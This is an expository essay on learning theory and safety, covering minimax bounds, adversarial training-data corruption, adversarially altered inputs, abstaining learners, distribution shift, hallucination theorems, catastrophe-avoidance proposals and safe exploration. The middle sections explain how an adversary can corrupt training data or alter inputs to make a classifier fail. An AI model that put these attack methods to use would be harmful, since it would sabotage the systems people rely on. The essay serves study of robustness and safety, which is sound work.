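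None of this proves that statisticians chose their questions to get publishable answers, though Leo Breiman later attacked the field's attachment to asymptotics. Matched rates also settle practical questions. Lafferty and colleagues report an analysis of whether extra unlabeled cases improve prediction. It divides the problem into six zones by how well separated the clusters in the data are, and the extra cases help in three of them. A hospital with many records but few confirmed diagnoses might well want to know which zone its data fall in.

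### How cautious minimax is

Minimax protects against uncertainty about which truth holds. A hospital that chose program B, for example, has already allowed for the possibility that the infection is common. The criterion offers less protection against other risks.

Minimax risk averages the loss over samples. An expected loss of 0.01 could mean that every hospital has a loss of 0.01, or that 99 hospitals have no loss and the hundredth, which happened to draw misleading records, has a loss of 1. Statisticians can study the second possibility directly, as *High-probability minimax lower bounds* (2024) does, and Stone's definition uses the probability of a large error rather than the average error. But these probabilities, like δ in the PAC guarantee, are over the samples a hospital might draw, not over its patients. The theory also takes the loss function as given.

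Rates also leave out constants, which grew enormous in the later PAC theorems. Some statisticians have dealt with this. Fan (1993) showed in *Local Linear Regression Smoothers and Their Minimax Efficiencies* that a simple smoothing method is nearly optimal in its constant factors as well as its rate, which is a stronger and more useful kind of result than one about the rate alone.

The choice of class is probably the most serious limitation. Lafferty and colleagues describe two seemingly contradictory results about classification. Yuhong Yang found it as hard as estimating the whole regression function, so the rate depends heavily on the number of measurements (the dimension). Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov found it easier, with a rate of n^(−1/2) whatever the dimension. Both results are correct because Yang restricted the regression function, while Mammen and Tsybakov restricted the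 shape of the boundary between the two groups. "Worst case" means the worst case within such a restriction. If the real hospital lies outside it, the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

### The charge of pessimism

Many statisticians have had the opposite worry, that minimax guards too much against truths nobody expects. Leonard Savage, who held that a statistician should use personal probabilities, listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of conventional statistics in the preface to *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972). His objection has force in the hospital example, where one unlikely truth can determine the whole choice. (Minimax regret softens it by measuring each loss against the best result possible under the same truth.)

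The ordinary minimax method requires β to set its window width, and a cautious guess wastes data when the function is smoother than assumed. Adaptive estimation is one way to address this. Speckman (1985) shows in *Spline Smoothing and Optimal Rates of Convergence in Nonparametric Regression Models* that cross-validation, which tunes a method by how well it predicts points left out of the fit, reaches the minimax rate without known limits on roughness or noise, if the noise is normally distributed. In *Optimal Spatial Adaptation to Inhomogeneous Smoothness*, Lepski, Mammen and Spokoiny (1997) let the window be wide where the function is smooth and narrow where it is not. Their method achieves optimal rates over a family of smoothness classes.

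Adaptation removes much of the waste, but the hospital can't confirm from the data alone that the adaptive estimate is accurate. If the truth is flat, the estimate may be very accurate, but by the two-point argument the same data could have come from a truth with a spike. A valid margin of error has to allow for that spike unless the hospital has some other reason to exclude it. For a safety question, the margin may matter more than the estimate.

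Instance-dependent rates address Savage's objection differently, by describing how hard the problem at hand is instead of the hardest problem in the class. In triage, the hard patients are those for whom waiting is almost as likely to be right as seeing a doctor at once, or the reverse. Mammen and Tsybakov showed that when few patients are this close to the borderline, the excess error over the best possible rule can shrink nearly as fast as 1/n. Local minimax theory similarly takes the supremum only over truths near a given one. Its classical theorem, due to Jaroslav Hájek and Le Cam, requires the quantity of interest to vary smoothly with the truth. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla (2024), in *Generalized van Trees inequality*, develop local bounds for cases where it doesn't.

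Both approaches bring the theory closer to typical problems by giving less weight to unlikely truths, so a researcher worried about rare failures may not count this as progress.

Distributionally robust optimization keeps the worst case and moves it somewhere else. Wald's worst case, like that of PAC learning, covers an unknown truth but not a change after training. The robust version chooses the predictor h that minimizes

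sup over Q in U of E_Q[loss(h(x), y)],

where U is a set of distributions around the one that produced the training data. Q is the distribution that the predictor might meet in use, so the supremum now covers distribution shift. Control engineers had already put the game against Nature to similar use. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Statistical game*, places a modern version of it at the heart of H-infinity control, which designs controllers for the worst disturbance.

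Suppose U allows any group of patients to become up to k times as common as before. The lethal triage rule is wrong about one patient in 10,000, so with k = 10 its worst-case error rate is 0.1 percent. With k = 10,000, it is 100 percent, because U then includes a population in which everybody has the condition. The method can therefore reveal a high error rate in a small group of patients that the average would hide. But with a 0-or-1 loss, the score doesn't distinguish lethal errors from harmless ones.

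The hospital must also compute the supremum from a sample. If none of its training cases had the condition, it can't discover the failure by reweighting them. Other versions define U by a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. These can include patients unlike any in the records, but only if someone has chosen a sensible measure of how similar patients are. Someone must also choose the size of U, which leaves out the epidemic if it is too small. If U includes every conceivable population, and a fatal delay counts far more than a needless consultation, the best rule is to send everybody to a doctor.

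## Safety-like questions that learning theorists did study

Since the 1980s, several groups of learning theorists have proved theorems about corrupted training data, inputs altered by an adversary, populations that differ from the training data, and learners that may answer "I don't know". A program that sends everybody to a doctor is safe but useless, so these theorists asked how much better a learner can do. They also quantified the drawbacks of each kind of protection, which were often large. This work is the best evidence against the premise that the field ignored safety questions.

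### Corrupted training data

Valiant's 1985 paper introduced malicious noise, and Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out its limits a few years later. In their model, each training example is genuine with probability 1 − β. Otherwise an adversary chooses any input and label it likes. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution and the internal state of the learner. The learner must still reach an error rate below ε on genuine cases.

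For any class that meets a mild condition, no learner can do this unless

β < ε/(1 + ε).

To get an error rate below 1 percent, a hospital must keep bad records below one in 101, however much data it collects.

A simplified version of the proof uses two rules that disagree only about whether one kind of patient, making up 1 percent of arrivals, can wait. The adversary replaces one record in 101 with a false record of this kind of patient, carrying the wrong label. Among the 100 genuine records, one on average describes the same kind of patient with the right label. The hospital therefore sees both labels equally often whichever rule is correct, and can only guess. If it guesses wrong, it misjudges 1 percent of arrivals.

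Random mistakes do far less damage. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird had already shown that for some classes a learner can tolerate randomly flipped labels at any rate below one half. Learners that see only positive examples are much more fragile. Kearns and Li prove that when the rule is a list of required facts chosen from 20, such a learner can tolerate only a corruption rate below ε/19, or about one bad record in 1,900 when ε is 1%. The procedure in Valiant's 1984 paper that never told an urgent patient to wait was a learner of this type, so the paper's most safety-like guarantee was also unusually easy to sabotage.

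Kearns and Li were thinking of faulty teachers and unreliable transmission equipment. They saw little sense in assuming nothing about the distribution while assuming that errors were well behaved. They mentioned applications in which negative examples are rare but "must be classified accurately when they do occur", but also pointed out that a hypothesis can ignore very unlikely examples.

Later theorists turned the question about sabotage into one about sample size by asking how many examples a learner needs when the corruption rate is just below the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner facing a corruption rate of ε/(1+ε) − Δ needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d is the VC dimension. For the hospital's points score, with d = 21 and ε = 0.01, that is about 31,000 cases at Δ = 0.001 and 1.2 million at Δ = 0.0001, ignoring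 constant factors. Research on the model continues. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares it with one in which the adversary picks which examples to corrupt.

### Altered inputs

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. Theorists responded with a stricter kind of error. Let U(x) be the set of altered versions of x that an adversary might present. The robust risk of a predictor h is

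P( h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ).

A patient now counts as an error if any permitted change to the record would make the answer wrong. The risk is still an average over patients, but it takes the worst permitted change for each one.

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) calculated how many more examples a learner needs when its inputs can be deliberately altered. Their model can be pictured as two groups of patients, with k measurements per patient. The groups differ a little on every measurement, and the noise in any single measurement is much larger than the difference. One labeled example is enough to reach an error rate of 1 percent, because the small differences add up over thousands of measurements. If every measurement can be changed by up to γ, about γ²√k examples are enough, and no algorithm can succeed with fewer than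 about γ²√k / log k, where both figures are up to a constant factor. With 10,000 measurements, √k is 100.

The learner needs extra examples because training on a single patient copies that patient's noise into its weights. For an ordinary new patient the resulting errors mostly cancel, but an adversary can nudge every measurement in the direction that makes the errors add up. Averaging over more patients shrinks the errors until nudges of size γ no longer matter. The lower bound requires only one fixed nudge per group, so it also applies to a change in the population that nobody designed.

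Experiments showed a similar gap. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a network trained to resist attacks fitted its training images almost perfectly but correctly classified only 47 percent of attacked test images, compared with about 87 percent of unaltered ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the corresponding network correctly classified about 90 percent of attacked images. Schmidt and colleagues suggested an explanation for the difference, based on a second model with binary features. In that model, rounding each value to one of two levels removes the need for extra data, so how much extra data robustness requires depends heavily on the kind of data involved.

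Two papers soon qualified the result. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) showed that the additional examples need no labels, which makes them cheaper. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proved that in some models more data at first widens the gap between robust and standard predictors.

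Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, returned to the distribution-free setting. They proved that a finite VC dimension is still enough for robust learning, whatever U is, though the sample size in their result can be exponential in that dimension. The learner may also have to choose a predictor from outside H. They constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a robust predictor, but no learner restricted to the class can reliably find one.

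In the basic version of their construction, each rule is wrong on some inputs close to ordinary ones, and no two rules are wrong on the same input. A limited sample doesn't reveal which rule's mistakes lie near inputs that matter, but a majority vote of any three rules is right everywhere. The optimal PAC learners of the previous decade had exploited the same advantage of voting, so tools that theorists had developed for rates also helped with a safety question.

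### Learners that may decline to answer

A hospital can also let its program pass hard cases to a doctor. C. K. Chow published the classic analysis of this "reject option" in 1970. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a referral as a loss of t, the best policy is to refer a patient whenever the probability that the more likely answer is wrong exceeds t. At t = 0.05, the program answers only when it is at least 95 percent sure. But the policy needs accurate probabilities, which a hospital won't have for a condition missing from its records.

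Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, required a stronger guarantee. In their KWIK framework, named after the title, an adversary picks the correct rule from H and then presents inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner must give an accurate answer or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the answer, possibly with noise. A run fails if any answer is inaccurate, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. Learners are measured by how many times they say "I don't know", and fewer is better. Because the adversary chooses the inputs, the guarantee holds however the population changes.

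Suppose again that there are 2^20 hypotheses, one of which is always right, and that there is no noise. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can follow the majority of the hypotheses that have been right so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those hypotheses, so the learner makes at most 20 mistakes. If the learner must never make a mistake, the basic enumeration method answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. Each "I don't know" may eliminate just one hypothesis, so the learner may have to say it 1,048,575 times.

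Some classes do require that many. Suppose exactly one of 2^20 possible patient profiles is urgent and nobody knows which. A learner that is allowed to err can tell every patient to wait until its first mistake identifies the urgent profile, but that mistake is telling an urgent patient to wait. A KWIK learner must refer every profile it hasn't seen before, until the urgent one comes up or it has ruled out all the others.

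Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, studied the ground in between. With k mistakes allowed, they showed that (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) answers of "I don't know" are enough, and for k = 1 they improved this to √(2|H|). With 2^20 hypotheses:

| Mistakes allowed | "I don't know" answers, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | about 1,448 |
| 3 | 128 |
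| 4 | 80 |
| 20 | 0 |

Nearly all the referrals are needed to rule out the first mistake. Allowing one mistake would therefore avoid most of them, which helps when a mistake is merely worse than a referral but not when a single mistake would be catastrophic.

KWIK learning needs few referrals for some classes. If a severity score is an exact weighted sum of 20 measurements, a learner needs at most 20 referrals and is never wrong. With noise, Li and colleagues give a bound that grows as n³/ε⁴, where n is the number of measurements. For 20 measurements and ε = 0.01, that is about 800 billion referrals before constants and logarithms. They also assume that the correct rule belongs to H. Sayedi and colleagues judged that "very few problems" have effective solutions in the framework.

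The framework came from reinforcement learning, where a learner's actions determine which data it sees and it must identify which parts of its environment it still needs to explore. Li and colleagues mentioned avoiding serious mistakes only as a further use, so a reader looking for work on AI safety in 2008 could easily have missed the framework.

### Unfamiliar populations

During an epidemic, a hospital may have many records of new patients before it knows which of them needed a doctor. Shai Ben-David and colleagues bounded the error in this situation in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). For every h in H,

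error on new patients ≤ error on old patients + A + λ.

Here A is the largest change, from the old population to the new, in how often any two rules in H disagree. λ is the smallest sum of error rates on the two populations that any single rule in H can achieve. Suppose the program's error rate on old patients is 1 percent, and the two rules whose rate of disagreement changes most disagree on 2 percent of old patients and 32 percent of new ones. Then A is 30 percent, and the bound is 31 percent plus λ. The hospital can estimate A from unlabeled records but not λ, which will be large if the epidemic changes which symptoms are urgent.

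*Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from hardness results in this area that a distribution-free guarantee under arbitrary shift needs either structural assumptions or permission to abstain. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues chose abstention in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). Their learner gets labeled examples from a distribution P and unlabeled inputs from another distribution Q, possibly chosen by an adversary. The same rule must be correct for both distributions, but they can otherwise differ completely. The learner must have a low error rate on the Q inputs it answers and must rarely decline inputs from P. This was the first nontrivial guarantee of its kind, even for rules as simple as whether a temperature falls within an interval.

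The algorithm starts with a rule that fits the old records, then searches for another that agrees with it on nearly all old patients but disagrees on many new ones. The program refers the patients on whom the two rules disagree, and the search continues until no such rule remains. If an epidemic gives the rare lethal condition to half of all new patients, the search will find the conflict between the lethal triage rule and the correct one, and the program will refer those patients. But if the condition still affects only one new patient in 10,000, the conflict may be too small to trigger a referral, so the method addresses distribution shift but not rare, severe errors.

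The limit on referrals covers only the old population, so the program might refer everybody during the epidemic. The algorithm runs efficiently if it can call a procedure that minimizes empirical risk, but that minimization is intractable for many classes. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, placed the difficulty of the problem between that of ordinary PAC learning and that of learning when no hypothesis is perfect.

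Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan looked for efficient algorithms by letting the learner reject a whole population. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), the learner tests the unlabeled new records and either certifies a low error rate on them or raises an alarm. It must not raise the alarm if the population hasn't changed. The model yields efficient algorithms for points scores and decision trees, provided the old measurements follow a bell curve or are evenly spread over yes-or-no facts. The theorists got a usable guarantee about shift by making assumptions about the distribution, though PAC learning's great attraction had been that it needed none.

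A test that rejects any detectable change would reject data from most real hospitals. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) studied algorithms that tolerate some change. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended certifiable guarantees to neural networks. At least three more papers on the theory of shift appeared in 2026: *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues), *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* and *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*.

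### Why language models guess

Adam Kalai, who had worked on reliable learning and co-wrote the 2020 paper on shift, later applied learning theory to false statements by language models. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) concerns arbitrary facts that nobody can infer from other facts, such as who wrote an obscure article. A model is calibrated if the probability it gives to a group of statements roughly matches the share of them that are true. The paper proves that a calibrated model has a minimum rate of false statements, close to the share of these arbitrary facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of them appear only once, the model should invent facts about a fifth of the time, even if every training document is accurate.

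In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) related hallucination to ordinary classification. A model that generates only valid statements can also sort valid statements from invalid ones, so where sorting is hard, generating will produce errors. Their lower bound on the rate of false output is roughly twice the error rate in sorting. The bound applies to base models, which have only learned to predict text, but a system that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

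"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucination persists after further training because of how models are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. The paper proposes subtracting points for errors. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 90 percent, which is Chow's calculation applied to benchmark scoring.

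*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) disputes the more pessimistic reading of a related set of impossibility theorems. Even if a model must fail on infinitely many inputs, the total probability of those inputs can be tiny, given enough good data. This is reassuring for most uses, but less so when the rare inputs are the ones that matter.

### Early alignment proposals

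AI alignment researchers borrowed these tools as early as 2016. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for guarantees that a system makes "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period. One of its eight topics was detecting inputs whose correct classification the training data don't determine. The example was a much-told parable about a network that learned to distinguish Soviet from American tanks by the weather, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine. A better system would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks under cloud and ask for clarification.

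KWIK learning was their main precedent, since it does not assume a fixed distribution and makes no errors once its conditions hold. They considered a method that is right 95 percent of the time inadequate where one error could be disastrous. But they acknowledged that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes and that the true rule had to be among the hypotheses. A version by István Szita and Csaba Szepesvári relaxed the second condition, but the number of human labels it needed could grow exponentially with the number of measurements.

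Paul Christiano, who finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 before turning to alignment research (Filan, 2021), proposed a different model in *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016). A catastrophe is an event so bad that it must not happen even once. During training, but not in use, the learner can ask an oracle, perhaps a human reviewer, whether any imagined sequence of observations and actions would be catastrophic. The learner's performance is measured by the probability of a catastrophe and the reward it earns if there is none.

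This gets around the lack of rare disasters in the data by letting the learner train on disasters that have never occurred. Before each episode, the learner searches all possible environments for one in which it would cause a catastrophe, adds that case to its training data with a penalty, and repeats. If the underlying learner is competent, the number of corrections is limited. The search is difficult because there are so many possible environments. One patient described by 20 yes-or-no facts gives about a million possibilities, but a sequence of ten such patients gives 2^200, or about 10^60. Christiano suggested replacing the search with an adversary that learns to find failures, but doubted that this would work on its own.

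The model also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A commenter objected that this is impossible if the oracle judges only outcomes, since some environments produce the bad outcome regardless of the action. A solution would need limits on the environment or an oracle that judges decisions. *Online Learning 2*, a follow-up that used results on repeated choice under uncertainty, required a known distribution of inputs and a simulation that the system couldn't escape. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* later studied how to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour, partly because adversarial training has shortcomings.

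### Why this work stayed smaller

There is little evidence of how large these strands are. Schmidt and colleagues wrote in 2018 that nobody had thoroughly investigated generalization under attack, and Goldwasser and colleagues found no earlier guarantee for arbitrary shift, even on intervals. But authors who announce a first result have some incentive to describe the field as empty. The same names also recur. Omar Montasser co-wrote both the 2019 robustness paper and the 2020 shift paper, and his thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), covers both subjects. Konstantinos Stavropoulos co-wrote most of the later work on shift cited here. This suggests a small community, but following references from a handful of papers would turn up repeated names even in a large community. A count of conference papers by topic would be much better evidence.

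If these strands are smaller, impossibility results are probably part of the reason. PAC learning also has impossibility results, but for classes of finite VC dimension, its lower bounds only raise the number of examples a learner needs. The limit on malicious noise holds for any number of examples, so a theory of sample size can add little. Theorists took up safety questions most readily when they could turn them into questions about rates. Later work on malicious noise studied how much data a learner needs as the noise rate approaches the limit, and Schmidt and colleagues also framed robustness in terms of sample size.

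The guarantees were also impractical. A hospital would be unlikely to install a program that might refer a million patients before it was ready, or every patient during an epidemic.

The timing partly fits the explanation that theorists respond to failures of real systems. The theory of altered inputs came about five years after the 2013 demonstrations, and the first hallucination theorem discussed here came a year after ChatGPT. Malicious noise and KWIK fit less well, since theorists studied both before learning systems were powerful.

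Definitions may have been the largest obstacle, because theorists lacked the agreement that had helped them with the logarithmic factor. For altered inputs, they have to choose U, and small changes to every pixel are convenient to analyze but cover only one of the many ways an input can go wrong. For shift, they can require a bound on the error, permission to decline single inputs, or an alarm for the whole population. For catastrophes, they need an oracle to recognize them. Theorists who choose differently are solving different problems, so a sharper bound for one problem may not help with another.

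## Regret bounds and safe exploration

A program that adjusts one patient's medication every day, unlike a triage program, changes the cases it will face, because today's dose affects the patient's condition tomorrow. One bad dose may also do permanent harm. Theorists study such problems as reinforcement learning, in which a learner chooses actions and receives rewards. They usually measure success by regret, and most of their regret bounds hold only if the learner can recover from every mistake.

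### Regret and optimism

The simplest case is the bandit problem, which takes its name from the slot machine. A hospital has K treatments for a common complaint and gives one of them to each new patient. Each treatment has a fixed but unknown success rate. After T patients,

regret = T·μ* − total reward,

where μ* is the success rate of the best treatment and each success earns a reward of 1. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per patient shrinks toward zero. The best worst-case regret for bandits is of order √(KT). With four treatments and 10,000 patients that is 200 lost successes, constants aside.

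To get there, the hospital has to try treatments that may turn out to be poor. The standard method is optimism in the face of uncertainty:

1. For each treatment, compute the success rate so far and a margin of error, which shrinks as the number of trials grows.
2. Add the margin to the rate. The sum is roughly the highest success rate that the data still allow.
3. Give the next patient the treatment with the highest sum, then update the figures.

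Suppose treatment A has worked for 60 of 100 patients and treatment B for 2 of 4. With a standard 95 percent margin, A's success rate could be as high as 0.74 and B's as high as 1. The learner picks the treatment with the higher upper limit, so the next patient gets B despite its worse record. If B goes on working half the time, its upper limit drops below A's after 30 more patients, and the learner returns to A.

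### The UCRL2 bound and the diameter

The medication program needs a richer model, the Markov decision process (MDP). It has S states (the patient's possible conditions), A actions (the possible doses) and a reward between 0 and 1 for each day. The probabilities for tomorrow's state depend only on today's state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Regret is now T times the best achievable long-run average reward, minus the total reward the learner collects.

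Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, extended optimism from single actions to whole models. Their algorithm, UCRL2, works out which MDPs are still compatible with the data, picks the one that promises the highest reward, and follows the best policy for it until new data justify another choice. With high probability its regret is at most of order

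D·S·√(A·T),

leaving out logarithms. D is the diameter of the MDP:

D is the largest value, over all pairs of states s and s′, of the smallest expected number of steps in which any policy can get from s to s′.

If suitable treatment can take the patient from any condition to any other within ten days on average, D is at most 10. An optimistic learner will sometimes end up in a bad state, and D limits how long it needs to get out. Death is a state with no exit, so including it makes D infinite, and the bound then places no limit on regret.

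*Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) points out that the learner doesn't need to know D, and gives the bound with its constant, 34. For 20 conditions, two doses and a diameter D of 10, at 95 percent confidence, the bound only drops below the largest possible regret after about 2.3 billion days. As with the later PAC theorems, the bound was of interest mainly for its rate.

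Jaksch and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can have regret below the order of √(DSAT). This left a factor of √(DS) between the upper and lower bounds, about 14 in the example. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) claimed to close this gap, up to logarithmic factors. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaced the global diameter in part of the analysis with a local one for each state.

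Theorists also worked to weaken their assumptions about the environment. *REGAL* (2012) recounts that results from 2007 and 2008 covered only unichain and ergodic MDPs, two restrictive classes, and that the UCRL2 bound then covered every MDP of finite diameter. *REGAL* itself covered weakly communicating MDPs. These may contain states that the learner leaves for good whatever it does, but a bad choice can never trap the learner permanently.

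An infinite diameter can also mean that there is a state the learner can't reach, rather than one it can't leave. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives an example in which the best average reward is 1 if a certain route opens with some tiny probability ε, and 1/2 if it never opens. The learner can never be sure that it should give up on the route, so its regret can't eventually slow to logarithmic growth, as it can in MDPs with a finite diameter.

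### A trap

Suppose a patient is stable on the current drug, which yields a reward of 0.5 a day. A new drug has permanent effects. In one possible world it cures the patient and yields 1 a day, and in the other it yields 0. Nothing distinguishes the two worlds until the patient takes the new drug. The program has 1,000 days.

Waiting k days before giving the new drug gives the program a regret of 0.5k if the drug cures and 0.5(1,000 − k) if it harms. The two regrets add up to 500 for every k, so at least one is 250 or more. Randomizing over k doesn't change the sum.

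| Strategy | Regret if the drug cures | Regret if the drug harms |
|---|---|---|
| Give it at once | 0 | 500 |
| Never give it | 500 | 0 |
| Toss a coin on the first day | 250 | 250 |
| Give it after 500 days | 250 | 250 |

The best achievable worst-case regret is therefore a quarter of the horizon. An optimistic learner gives the drug at once, and its worst-case regret is twice that of tossing a coin. If the effects wore off overnight, a one-day trial would show whether to continue the drug, with a regret of at most 0.5. Over a million days, the best achievable worst-case regret is 250,000 if the effects are permanent, compared with 0.5 if they wear off overnight.

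As in the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the agent can learn only by taking an irreversible action. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of worlds, in which two actions swap roles, to show that every algorithm has regret proportional to the horizon in at least one of the worlds.

Kosoy identifies two common ways theorists avoid the problem when they prove regret bounds. Some assume that the environment has no traps, for example by assuming that it has a finite diameter. Others divide time into episodes and reset the learner to its starting state after each one. A variant without resets compares the learner with the best policy from the learner's current state. Under that definition, a program that gives the harmful drug on the first day has a regret of about 0.5 instead of 500, because no policy could do better from the second day on. Kosoy adds that algorithms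 designed for low regret in this sense, over sufficiently general environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

These assumptions are reasonable for games and simulators, where restarting does no harm, but much less so for physical machines. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, complained that authors presented ergodicity, meaning that every state is reachable from every other, as "a harmless technical assumption" when it rarely held in interesting practical problems. For example, a robot helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash.

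### Exploring only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel proposed that the learner should explore only where it could probably return to its home state. The user sets a safety level, such as 0.95, and the learner must have a policy that would return it home with at least that probability if it were recalled at a random time.

They ruled out some simpler definitions of safety. A list of safe and forbidden states isn't enough, because a state may be harmless on one visit and dangerous on repeated visits. It also isn't enough for a way back to exist in every world the learner considers possible, because someone who knows that one of two paths leads home, but not which one, isn't safe.

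Deciding whether any policy meets the definition is NP-hard, so the paper uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It replaces the possible worlds with their average and subtracts a penalty wherever they disagree, which gives an estimate that is never higher than the true chance of return. The learner first computes the best way home from each state, then the best exploration plan that keeps this estimate above the safety level. The method can be very cautious. If an action leads home in one of two equally likely worlds and into a trap in the other, the true chance of return is 50 percent, but the penalty reduces the estimate to zero.

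In the drug example, this learner would never give the new drug, because its effects are permanent in both worlds. It avoids the harm but forgoes the cure, with a regret of 500. The guarantee also depends on the learner's initial beliefs, which must connect different parts of the environment well enough for the learner to find out about an action before taking it.

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from settings that the user already knows to be safe. Suppose a hospital is choosing a drug dose and can measure a safety score exactly. The score must stay above 0.5, and the hospital knows that it changes by at most 0.05 per milligram. A patient on 10 mg has a score of 0.8, so any dose from there up to just below 16 mg is safe. If the score just below 16 mg is 0.7, doses up to nearly 20 mg become available. The search stops where the score approaches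 0.5, even if a much higher dose would be safe and better. These safe ranges depend on the 0.05 limit, which the hospital must know in advance. SafeOpt itself handles noisy measurements with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to have similar outcomes.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combined this kind of model with the requirement of a way back, and tested it on a simulated rover near a Martian crater. The rover explored more than 80 percent of the area it could safely reach. Without the requirement to return, it soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. A version that checked for a way back but not for dangerous slopes treated every state as reachable. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) starts from a safe set whose states are all reachable from one another, and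 adds to it only where a proof shows that the learner can return. In effect, this keeps the assumption behind the finite diameter but applies it only to the states the learner already knows are safe.

In a constrained MDP, the learner maximizes reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit, much like the separate limit on deadly errors that Wald suggested in 1950. The limit usually applies to the expected cost, so a policy with a small chance of a very large cost may still satisfy it. A learner that doesn't know the constraint at first needs help to avoid violating it while learning. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the two most relevant guarantees for unknown constraints assume that the learner knows a strictly safe policy from the start, gets periodic resets and observes the safety costs.

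### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020) reversed the principle behind UCRL2 in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their learner assigns probabilities to a list of possible worlds. It considers the most probable worlds until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95 percent, then picks the policy with the best worst-case reward across those worlds. If it assigns 90 percent probability to the new drug curing, it must still consider the world where the drug harms, so it stays with the current drug, whereas at 97 percent it would give the new one.

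Such a learner would seldom try anything new, so it can defer to a mentor. It defers when the mentor might do much better than its own cautious plan, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero. In the long run, its policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers falls to zero.

Their main safety theorem covers events that nobody has thought to describe. Take any event that has never happened and that a computer could recognize within certain limits. Now imagine a world exactly like the real one, except that all rewards stop for ever once the event occurs. Until then the two worlds produce identical data, so experience can't make the imagined one less credible relative to the real one. A sufficiently pessimistic learner therefore always takes the imagined world into account and avoids causing the event. The probability that it never causes the event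 for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the initial probability of the real world and c is the ratio of the imagined world's probability to that. If w is one in a thousand and c is one in a hundred, a 99 percent guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. A period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can raise w considerably.

The theorem limits only the learner's own actions. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5. The learner comes to favour the better action, so an observer will eventually become 99 percent sure that the coin is biased, which would rarely happen if the mentor acted alone. A sufficiently pessimistic learner probably won't take the final step that makes the observer this sure, but the event still happens, usually on one of the mentor's turns. This is a serious gap for harms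 that build up gradually.

The learner is also an idealization. Its calculations are intractable except for very simple lists of worlds, and the real world must be on the list. The results don't show how long the learner takes to match the mentor. Cohen and Hutter note that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments.

### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy obtained a regret bound by giving the learner one extra action, which lets an advisor decide for that step. The advisor only has to avoid every action that destroys long-term value and have more than some small probability ε of taking an optimal one.

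The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It repeatedly picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. If so, the action must be safe, and the learner takes it; otherwise it delegates to the advisor.

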